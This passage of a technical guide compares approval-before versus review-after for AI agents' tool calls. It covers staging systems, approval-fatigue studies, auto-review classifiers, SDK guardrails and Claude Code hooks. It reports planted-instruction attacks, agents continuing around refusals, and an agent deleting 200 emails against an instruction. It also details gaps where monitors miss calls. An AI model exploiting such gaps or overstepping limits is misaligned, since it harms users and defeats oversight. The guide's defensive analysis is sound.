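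In another experiment, a separate agent built tools for a live computer cluster as other agents needed them. It built 25 tools and found a working `reverse` for all 12 that made changes. Agents with these tools completed 63 of 71 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that used ordinary shell commands. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tools showing the agents where to look. The experiments are good evidence that a model can write undo steps for this kind of system, but they measured task success and coordination rather than how completely each undo restored the earlier state.

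### Staging a whole task

CoAgent lets changes take effect but keeps a way to reverse them. Cordon, which Chen and colleagues compared with Git, holds changes back until the end of the task, then accepts or rejects them all together as one transaction.

Cordon handles local and external effects differently. It keeps changes to files in what Chen and colleagues call shadow state, a separate view of the project where only the agent can see its edits. Messages, network requests and other external actions go into an outbox. Each entry records the recipient, the content, the earlier results it drew on, and whether it has approval.

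At the end, Cordon checks the files and the outbox together. If they pass, it applies the file changes and releases the approved actions. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels whatever is still in the outbox.

Checking all the calls together can reveal a problem that no individual call shows. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step looks routine. Cordon's records link the secret in the log to the summary and the summary to the message, so Cordon can hold the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.

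Staging also shows what a command really does. In one test case, a helper command with an ordinary name added data to a file that controls remote access to the computer. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but would have deleted far more files than the policy allowed. Cordon detected both sets of changes in the staged copy and blocked them.

Chen and colleagues tried Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences prevented the harm in 14 tasks, noticed it too late in five and missed it in 26, while Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers built the tasks around risks that Cordon checks for and did not test the original defences, so the perfect score probably overstates Cordon's advantage in real use.

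The review didn't noticeably hurt the agent's performance on harmless tasks from two public benchmarks. Its success rate rose from 87.5% to 90% on one and stayed at 100% on the other. On risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the reviewer approved everything, but fell to 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected them, because the agent stopped sooner.

An outbox would hold the shop's $300 refund and the email that mentions it. The supervisor could check both against the order and cancel them together. But, as with a pending entry, the agent must write the email without knowing whether the refund will succeed. The shop would do better to release the refund first and let the agent write the email once the provider confirms the refund.

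### Comparing the result with the approval

Someone still has to decide whether a staged result is right. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that automates much of that decision. The application states the permitted result before the call runs, and EffectMatch then checks the actual result against it.

Their main example is an invoice. The application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database, however, has a trigger, a rule that makes a further change automatically, and this one adds a notification that nobody approved. The call would normally report success and leave both changes in place. EffectMatch handles it as follows:

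1. It ties the approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If the vendor goes onto a blocklist in the meantime, the approval no longer counts.
2. It runs the command in a database transaction and keeps the transaction open, so nothing is permanent yet.
3. It collects every change in the tables it monitors, including those made by triggers.
4. It compares the changes with the approved result and finds the extra notification.
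5. It cancels both changes and saves the rejection. Later tasks read this decision before they start, so they don't treat the invoice as paid.

EffectMatch commits only if the results match. If it can't establish that it has seen every relevant change, it doesn't commit either.

The approved result can be quite specific. In one customer-service task, an order contained a phone that had arrived and a phone case that hadn't shipped. The correct result was to cancel the case, refund 35 and leave the phone alone. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected it. The same comparison would catch a $300 refund for a $40 lamp, as long as someone other than the agent had worked out the $40. Zhang and colleagues don't let the agent write the approved result from its own call, because the comparison would then check the agent against itself.

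They introduced faults such as missing changes, altered values and extra writes, and counted how many wrong results each method saved permanently.

| Tasks and method | Correct results saved | Wrong results saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 business tasks, no check | 36 of 36 | 117 of 117 |
| 12 business tasks, discard after a tool error | 36 of 36 | 117 of 117 |
| 12 business tasks, EffectMatch | 36 of 36 | 0 of 117 |
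| 3 database tasks, no check | 9 of 9 | 27 of 27 |
| 3 database tasks, rules applied to the command | 9 of 9 | 27 of 27 |
| 3 database tasks, EffectMatch | 9 of 9 | 0 of 27 |

Waiting for an error message didn't help because the faulty runs could finish without one. The rules for database commands could stop an unapproved write that was visible in the command, but not one that a trigger made later.

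Another test shows why even an excellent reviewer may need to see the result. Zhang and colleagues prepared 38 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair looked identical before execution, but one was harmless and the other had a hidden harmful effect, so a reviewer who approved one had to approve the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, approved both cases in 8 pairs and blocked both in 30, which made it right on 38 of the 76 cases. A check after staged execution got all 76 right.

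The hardest part in practice is writing the approved result. For the 15 tasks in the table, the researchers calculated it with hand-written rules. For a larger test with 206 tasks, they used the saved result of an earlier correct run, which a business wouldn't normally have for a new request. The scores show that the comparison works once somebody supplies the right answer, but they don't measure how much work that takes. The method suits refunds, because a program can often calculate the amount from the order, but it is a poor fit for a request as vague as "tidy up the customer database".

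EffectMatch also worked with agents that chose their own tool calls. In 54 runs across three agent setups, the agents produced the right result every time, and EffectMatch saved it in 51 runs. The other three runs succeeded when repeated after the researchers fixed how the software triggered the final check.

### What staging costs

Staging combines the advantages of reviewing before and after execution, but only while the staged copy matches the real system closely enough.

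A copy becomes stale when the original changes. If an agent spends an hour editing a copy of the price list and a colleague updates the real one, the supervisor may approve a result based on old prices. EffectMatch avoids this by locking the relevant tables until it commits or cancels. Its comparison takes milliseconds, so the lock barely delays other programs. But if the transaction had to stay open until a supervisor approved it, every program that needed those tables might have to wait. When a person makes the decision, it is better to save the change as a pending entry for later review, as long as the software checks the current state again before committing.

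Separate copies can also conflict. Version control detects when two people change the same line, but Lyu and colleagues point out that merged code may fail to run even when no lines overlap. It may also no longer do what either agent intended. The trial release with the faulty version had this kind of conflict, since the two agents changed different things. A reviewer should therefore test the merged result as well as each agent's part.

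Making the copy takes time and may leave something out. Cordon copies the project's files before running a command, which delays the start on a large project. To limit the delay, it leaves out some folders that change often, including the one where Git keeps its history. EffectMatch adds about a millisecond to a simple business task. On one database operation, checking that no change could go unobserved raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. These delays are short compared with the seconds a model takes to reply, but waiting for a person to review a long queue of results would take much longer.

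Some services can't be staged. Lyu and colleagues chose immediate changes with an undo partly because an agent repairing a live cluster has to see how the cluster responds before it can continue. EffectMatch has the same limit with outside services that offer no draft or preview. It can restrict the request beforehand and read the result afterwards, but it can't withdraw what the service has done.

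Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with GitHub issues, which software teams use to track problems. After the agent's request, EffectMatch read the issue again and compared its fields with the approved ones. It detected a changed title in all 40 trials and prevented the next step from starting. It also stopped whenever it couldn't read the issue. The changes remained on GitHub.

A mismatch on an outside service therefore needs a new decision about how to repair it. EffectMatch treats a retry or a compensating action as a separate effect with its own approval. At the shop, a supervisor who discovers a wrong card refund can't fix it by pressing "reject". Someone has to decide whether to ask the customer for the $260, and the email stays on hold until they do.

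## How well people and models review

An approval gate can hold a mistaken $300 refund until a supervisor answers, but the supervisor may still approve it. A gate prevents harm only when its reviewer recognises a bad call, and people who answer one prompt after another seem to miss most bad calls.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post announcing auto mode as the default. An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. Most of the calls are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so inattention may explain only part of the difference.

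Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. It also leads people to switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned on the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people a questionnaire before a study of consent screens. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The possible answers included "sometimes", so some of the 13 may do this only occasionally.

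Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything.

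About three quarters of the practitioners check more closely when a request would write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when they didn't expect the request. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software that learns from past clicks could learn to approve requests nobody read.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that as users gain experience, they more often let Claude Code run without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of the shift away from approving each action may be people changing a default they never liked, because Claude Code asked for every approval unless the user changed the settings. An interruption can't prevent a call that has already run, so these users have moved some way towards confirm-after-execute. The figures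 don't show whether they catch more mistakes.

In 105 of the 290 public reports of damage by coding agents that Zhong and colleagues collected, failed user review was a contributing cause. In 80 of those, the user had let calls through automatically. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the call. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These reports show how review fails, but they can't show how often, because nobody files a report when a reviewer stops the damage.

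### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic has published the largest direct test. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the post doesn't say whether Anthropic randomized where in the session the dangerous prompt appeared.

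The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. Still, 13.6% would have to be a large underestimate for the true catch rate to be acceptable for refunds.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Adding a second reviewer, such as a person, helps less when both reviewers find the same commands hard to judge. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they would have refused about 16 if the two had missed commands independently.

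Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the work could explain some of the gap.

### What the approval screen shows

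People review tool calls better when the screen gives them information they can judge. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers and 960 decisions in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows the problem.

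Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
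| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It didn't show whether this broke the rules.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The effect of rearranging them is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the researchers estimated that the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, each of the two screens had 7 harmful approvals out of 30.

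Better screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests, which matters more when harmful requests are rare. If 1 request in 100 were harmful and the rates in the table stayed the same, moving from the short description to the last screen would lead people to refuse about 31 more harmful requests and about 580 more legitimate ones for every 10,000 requests. In practice, people who rarely see a harmful request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

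Developers can also narrow what "Always Allow" permits. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers limited permissions, such as searching only within one project folder, and asks again when a call goes beyond them. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, and earlier permissions covered 41.9% of the calls. The published results cover what people chose and preferred, but not how many harmful calls they stopped.

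### Reviewing ten calls instead of two hundred

If reviewers don't have enough attention for every call, it makes sense to focus on the irreversible ones. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls in a session, and 10 of them are irreversible. On average, those irreversible calls include one harmful call every two sessions.

In an example with invented catch rates, a reviewer who has to answer 200 prompts catches 30% of harmful calls, and one who has to answer only 10 catches 90%.

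| What the reviewer checks | Assumed catch rate | Harmful irreversible calls stopped per session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 200 calls | 30% | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| Only the 10 irreversible calls | 90% | 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 |

Over 100 sessions, the reviewer with 200 prompts would stop 15 of the 50 harmful calls, and the reviewer with 10 prompts would stop 45.

The second result depends on sorting the calls correctly. If the sorting misses 3 of the 10 irreversible calls, and harm is equally likely in each, the reviewer stops 0.315 harmful calls on average instead of 0.45. The two policies perform equally well when the sorting finds a third of the harmful calls. This leaves some room for error, but mislabeling a single general email tool could erase the advantage, because every message the agent sends would skip the review.

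The assumed 90% is also higher than any rate found in the user studies. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best screen caught about 76% of harmful calls, and they did not know how rare such calls are in ordinary work.

Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that review works much less well than this. If a reviewer catches 17% of harmful calls in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, reviewing all 200 stops about 0.04 harmful calls per session. Reviewing only 10 at the early rate stops 0.085, about twice as many, but more than four in five harmful calls still get through. Cutting the number of prompts is therefore not enough if the remaining ones are hard to judge.

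When reviewers get fewer prompts, they have time for better ones. The median decision on the best screen took 33 seconds. At that rate, 200 decisions would take almost two hours, and 10 would take under six minutes.

The example leaves out harm from the other 190 calls. Someone can in principle undo those calls, but only if they notice the problem in time. Developers increasingly have a model review such calls instead of leaving them unchecked.

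### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a model called a classifier reviews riskier calls. It checks shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the user's project, unless a narrow rule set by the user already allows them. It does not check file reads or searches.

Besides hiding tool outputs from the classifier, Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. At first, the classifier saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic has since added some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

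The decision has two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter blocks the call, the model examines the same information again and reasons before deciding.

On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

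With only 52 cases, the true miss rate is plausibly anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't give permission to overwrite a branch's shared history.

When the classifier refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running without a screen. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

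The instruction about workarounds addresses a real problem. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking and continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals.

A reviewer built like auto mode would be a poor judge of the $300 refund. It would receive the customer's message about a broken lamp but not the result of `get_order`, which contained the lamp's $40 price. The shop could fix this by having ordinary code, rather than the agent, look up the price and pass it to the reviewer.

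### Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to do something outside it, such as making a network request that the sandbox blocks. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these approval requests to a second agent instead of a person. Actions the sandbox permits run without review, so what the second agent reviews depends on the sandbox's settings.

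The reviewer approves or refuses each request and gives a reason. After a refusal, Codex has to find a substantially safer approach or stop and ask the user. OpenAI ends the run after repeated refusals to discourage attempts to get around the reviewer.

*Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) relays OpenAI's figures that the reviewer approves 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox and that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often. At that approval rate, the reviewer refuses 9 of every 1,000 requests. The website Claw Times reports that Codex found a safer path by itself in more than half of such cases. That leaves fewer than 5 requests for a person to deal with, which is consistent with the 200-fold drop.

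OpenAI tested Auto-review on requests from March 2026 that its own users had approved, and Auto-review refused 0.9% of them. This is the false-alarm rate only if the users were right to approve every request, which the evidence on approval fatigue makes doubtful.

### Comparing the published rates

| Reviewer | What the developer tested it on | Harm missed | Harmless calls refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
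| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% | |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Auto mode | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff | | 0.4% |
| Auto-review | Actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% | |
| Auto-review | Planted instructions | 0.7% | |
| Auto-review | Requests that OpenAI's users had approved | | 0.9%, if the users were right |

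The two companies used different cases, so Auto-review's 9.7% doesn't necessarily make it better than auto mode, at 17%. Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, whereas OpenAI added artificial ones because dangerous actions are rare in its traffic. Both companies also measured their own products. OpenAI says Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

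Anthropic commissioned one outside comparison, from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence of which reviewer is better, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models without a reviewer, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Auto-review reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

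Li and colleagues tested auto mode independently and got a very different result. They replayed 1,435 calls from 50 real sessions, including 291 that they had identified as going beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode refused 6 of the 291, a miss rate of 98%. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another project, and auto mode approved the deletion as an ordinary file operation.

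Li and colleagues don't call this a defect, because auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves or that the user didn't want, and most of the 291 calls were routine operations in a new place. ConLeash, which they designed to detect such crossings, caught 278. A published miss rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as a miss. To learn how often a reviewer approves wrong refunds, a shop would have to write its own list of them.

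Ordinary code can also track where data came from and block a call without using a model. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor for cases like the invoice rows. In tests with planted instructions, one agent caused forbidden effects in 52 of 120 runs without the monitor and 6 of 120 with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 harmless tasks without the monitor and 100 with it. These results depend on complete records of the agent's actions. When some records were missing and the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the agent completed only about 77% of harmless tasks.

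### What reviewers catch afterwards

There is much less evidence about review after execution. In the reports Zhong and colleagues studied, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people don't report damage they haven't seen. Users often noticed too late to undo all the damage. Among the reports that recorded whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully repair.

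These users mostly found the damage by chance, not by checking for it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, just over half of the practitioners said they check the result after the agent finishes, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or overloaded with information. They also cite a study by Gao and colleagues, which found that code changes written with AI were merged faster and drew fewer comments and reviews than changes written by people alone.

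Better tools for reading an agent's history may not solve this. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a new display helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

Models can also review finished work. OpenAI has a model that reviews every pull request inside the company. The company chose to let the model miss somewhat more errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many. That tradeoff may suit code that tests and colleagues will check again, but it would suit the evening review of refunds less well, since a $300 error missed there may never come up again.

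Agents can catch some of their own mistakes if the software shows them what each command changed. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. When the agents used the researchers' staging filesystem, YoloFS, they noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the agents left them for the user to judge before the commit.

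### Does either ordering catch more?

No published study seems to have compared how many harmful calls people catch when they review the same calls before and after execution, and the closest studies make other comparisons.

Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate steps rather than only at the end. This preference doesn't show how many errors people catch. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared three ways of checking actions before they run: approving each one, having a model review it, and writing rules in advance. The rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than either of the other methods, and people explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions that went ahead.

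The paired cases in EffectMatch provide the closest evidence for models, but EffectMatch selected pairs that looked identical before execution, so a reviewer at that stage could not score well.

A developer can still use the earlier calculation of expected losses to work out what share of harmful actions a later review would have to catch. If undoing a file edit removes 95% of the harm, a later reviewer would need to catch just over 14% of harmful edits to beat Anthropic's testers, and about 80% to beat people using the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

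## Reading a safety claim for its ordering

A shop choosing a support agent will usually learn how the agent's tool calls are reviewed from a vendor's description. Phrases such as "human in the loop" or "blocked by a guardrail" indicate that a check exists but rarely when it happens, and most of them stay true even if money is sent before the check.

### Six phrases that fit either ordering

| Phrase | If the check comes before the refund | If the check comes after it | Question to ask |
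| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Human in the loop" | A supervisor approves each refund before the framework dispatches it | A supervisor watches refunds go out and can stop the agent | Does the refund go out if the supervisor never answers? |
| "Requires approval" | The refund waits for a yes | The agent sends the refund, and the case stays open until a supervisor approves it | What has the agent already done while the approval is pending? |
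| "Reviewed" | A supervisor reads the proposed refund | A supervisor reads the day's refunds in the evening | Can a refund go out on a day when nobody reviews anything? |
| "Blocked" | The framework never dispatches the call | The framework withholds the receipt from the model | Where is the money after a block? |
| "Guardrail" | A check finishes before the tool starts | A check runs alongside the tool or reads its output | Does the tool wait for the check to finish? |
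| "Halts on violation" | The framework stops before the call that would break the rule | The call breaks the rule, and the framework stops the next one | Does the violating call itself run? |

People use "requires approval" for checks both before and after an action, although it sounds the firmest of these phrases. An employee's expense claim, for example, requires approval even though the employee has already paid the restaurant. Read literally, "halts on violation" fits a later check better, since a violation occurs only once something has broken the rule.

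The wording of a safety claim often leaves unclear whether review happens before or after a tool call runs. "Every refund is reviewed" omits who reviews the refund and when, so it would be true of a CrewAI step that shows a person the output of a method that has already sent the money. A clearer sentence states who does what before what. For example, OpenAI writes that when a tool call needs approval, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". A reader can tell from this that the call waits and that silence doesn't count as approval, but still has to find out which calls need approval.

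### A guardrail that races the agent

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, "guardrail" can mean a check on the user's message, on a tool call before it runs, on the tool's output or on the agent's final answer. A developer who adds any one of these can truthfully say that the agent has guardrails. The check on the user's message, called an input guardrail, is probably the easiest to misread because it sounds as if it must run first. By default, it starts at the same time as the agent, so what it prevents depends on how far the agent gets before the check finishes.

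Suppose the shop adds an input guardrail that uses a small model to spot customers trying to trick the agent. A customer writes that order 123 cost $300, everything in it arrived broken, and the manager has already agreed to a full refund. The message contains all the details the refund tool needs, so the agent calls `issue_refund` without looking up the order. The times in this example are invented.

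| Time | Guardrail runs alongside the agent | Guardrail runs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 seconds | The guardrail and the agent's model both start | The guardrail starts, and the model waits |
| 1.5 seconds | The model proposes a $300 refund, and the SDK dispatches it | The guardrail is still checking |
| 2.0 seconds | The payment provider sends $300 | The guardrail is still checking |
| 3.0 seconds | The guardrail detects the trick, and the SDK raises an error | The guardrail detects the trick, and the SDK raises the same error |
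| Money sent | $300 | $0 |

The application can't use the error to tell the two cases apart. When the sample code in OpenAI's guide catches this error, it prints "Guardrail blocked the request." If the shop copied that line and kept the default setting, its log would show a blocked request even though the customer kept the money. OpenAI also says that a triggered guardrail "halts execution", which is accurate in both cases because the guardrail stops whatever hasn't happened yet.

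If the guardrail had needed one second instead of three, it would have stopped the run before the model proposed anything. The same settings can therefore prevent a bad refund on one run and fail to stop one on another, when the guardrail's model is slower. A successful demonstration doesn't show that the guardrail will finish in time on the next run.

A user of version 0.1.0 of the Python library reported that the guardrail tripped and raised its error, but the record of the run showed the agent's tools executing afterwards. The user had expected the agent to stop at once without calling any tools. Raising an error signals that a check has failed, but it doesn't necessarily cancel work already started elsewhere in the program.

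The SDK now lets developers make the agent wait for the check by setting `run_in_parallel=False` in Python or `runInParallel: false` in JavaScript. By default, the two run together. OpenAI recommends waiting when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running them together when speed matters more than "avoiding speculative work". Work done before the check finishes does little harm if the agent is only drafting a reply that the application can discard, but it may include a real refund if the agent can send money.

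With the times in the table, if the agent waited for confirmation, an honest customer's refund would go through at 5.0 seconds instead of 2.0. Few customers would notice, so a shop whose agent can issue refunds has little reason to keep the default.

Even when it runs first, an input guardrail checks the customer's message, not the refund. The original message about the broken lamp was honest. The agent's mistake was the $300, which appeared only in the tool call. To catch that, the shop needs a check on the call, such as a tool guardrail or the `needsApproval` setting.

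Tool guardrails have gaps too, and not only for the SDK's built-in tools. According to OpenAI, they don't apply to handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. The SDK also has no direct setting for adding guardrails to an agent that a developer has turned into a tool for another agent. A vendor that uses these features can't accurately claim that "every tool call passes through a guardrail".

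### What "block" does in Claude Code

A hook in Claude Code is a check or script that runs automatically at a particular point in the agent's work. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than 30 of these points, which it calls events. When a script ends, it returns a number called an exit code to Claude Code. Anthropic describes exit code 2 as the way to signal "stop, don't do this", but its effect depends on the event.

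| Event | When the hook runs | What exit code 2 does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call runs | Prevents the call |
| `PostToolUse` | After a tool call succeeds | Sends the hook's message to Claude, but the tool has already run |
| `PostToolBatch` | After a group of parallel calls finishes | Stops the agent before the model's next turn |
| `TaskCreated` | While Claude is adding a task to its list | Rolls back the new task |
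| `Stop` | When Claude finishes responding | Makes Claude continue working |
| `PermissionRequest` | When Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission | Nothing |

The word "block" causes the same confusion. A hook can also return a structured decision, which can be "block" even when the hook runs after the tool and can't stop it. Hooks that run before a tool now use "deny", but Claude Code still accepts "block" from older ones and treats it as a refusal, so "block" stops a call only if the hook returns it before the tool runs.

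Suppose the shop runs its agent in Claude Code and gets its refund tool from an MCP server called `shop`. This script refuses any refund over $50:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
if jq -e '.tool_input.amount <= 50' > /dev/null; then
  exit 0
fi
echo "Blocked: refunds over \$50 need a supervisor" >&2
exit 2
```

The settings file tells Claude Code when to run it:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
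        "matcher": "mcp__shop__issue_refund",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/check-refund.sh",
            "args": [],
            "onFailure": "block"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

With these settings, the $300 refund never starts. If the developer changed `PreToolUse` to `PostToolUse`, the script would run after the payment provider had sent the money. Claude would still read "Blocked: refunds over $50 need a supervisor" and might tell the customer that no refund had been sent.

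A hook that runs after the refund can still replace the result that Claude sees, or stop Claude before it emails the customer. A vendor should describe the latter as stopping the agent after the refund, because "blocking the refund" would be false.

The `onFailure` line also affects what the vendor can claim. By default, Claude Code lets a call continue if the hook crashes, times out or doesn't exist at the given path. Claude Code's ordinary permission checks may still apply to the call, but they don't include the refund rule. Exit code 1, which programs conventionally use to report a failure, has the same effect unless the script also returns a valid decision. A misspelled path to `check-refund.sh` could therefore switch off the $50 limit, and the only sign would be an error notice.

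Setting `onFailure` to `"block"` blocks the call in all these cases, but it requires version 2.1.295 or later and works only for hooks that run a command or contact a web address. If a hook does its checking with an MCP tool whose server isn't connected, the agent's call goes ahead. Hooks written as functions in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, block the call if they time out. The claim "Hooks enforce our refund policy" could describe any of these systems.

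A hook can also miss actions that the developer expected it to cover. On Windows without Git Bash, Claude Code uses a different shell tool, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs. When a user mentions a file with the `@` sign, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so a hook on file reading doesn't run. Anthropic calls one filter that selects commands for a hook "best-effort" and advises developers to use the permission system for strict rules.

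### When the only gate is an instruction

Guardrails and hooks are at least code that runs outside the agent's model, while some agents have only a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ask first. A claim that an agent "asks before acting" could describe either arrangement.

In February 2026, Summer Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to sort her email. Yue is Meta Superintelligence Labs' director of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had handled a low-stakes test inbox well for weeks, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her answer.

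Yue's screenshot, which Willison (2026) describes, shows the agent running terminal commands to delete messages in bulk while she asks what it is doing. One command included a note describing it as the "nuclear option". Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's reply when she complained that it had acted without her approval: "I violated it." The agent also promised that this wouldn't happen again.

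Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software compresses earlier parts of the conversation. The compressed version apparently left out Yue's instruction. The press accounts draw on her posts and screenshots, so the cause is less certain than the deletion.

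Yue clearly told the agent to suggest changes first and make none until she agreed. But her instruction was only text in the model's input, and apparently no code made the delete commands wait for her approval. Her messages telling the agent to stop had the same weakness. Closing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model following instructions.

The weeks with the test inbox probably made the arrangement look safer than it was. The model followed the instruction during those weeks, but the test inbox didn't fill its memory as the larger inbox did. An approval gate would have worked the same way in both inboxes, because it doesn't need the model to remember anything.

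A buyer can test a vendor's safety claim by asking what would stop a tool call if the model failed to follow its instructions. The subject of the vendor's sentence often indicates whether the safeguard is code or model behavior. For example, "The refund service rejects any request that lacks a supervisor's approval" describes code that the buyer can ask to see, while "The agent always asks before issuing a refund" describes how a model tends to behave.

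The simplest protection for Yue might have been an email credential that allowed reading but not deleting. A gate on a "delete email" tool might not have helped, because the agent was using the terminal. Telling an agent to ask first is still worthwhile alongside a gate, because an agent that usually asks will make fewer calls that the gate has to block.

### What the MCP standard asks for

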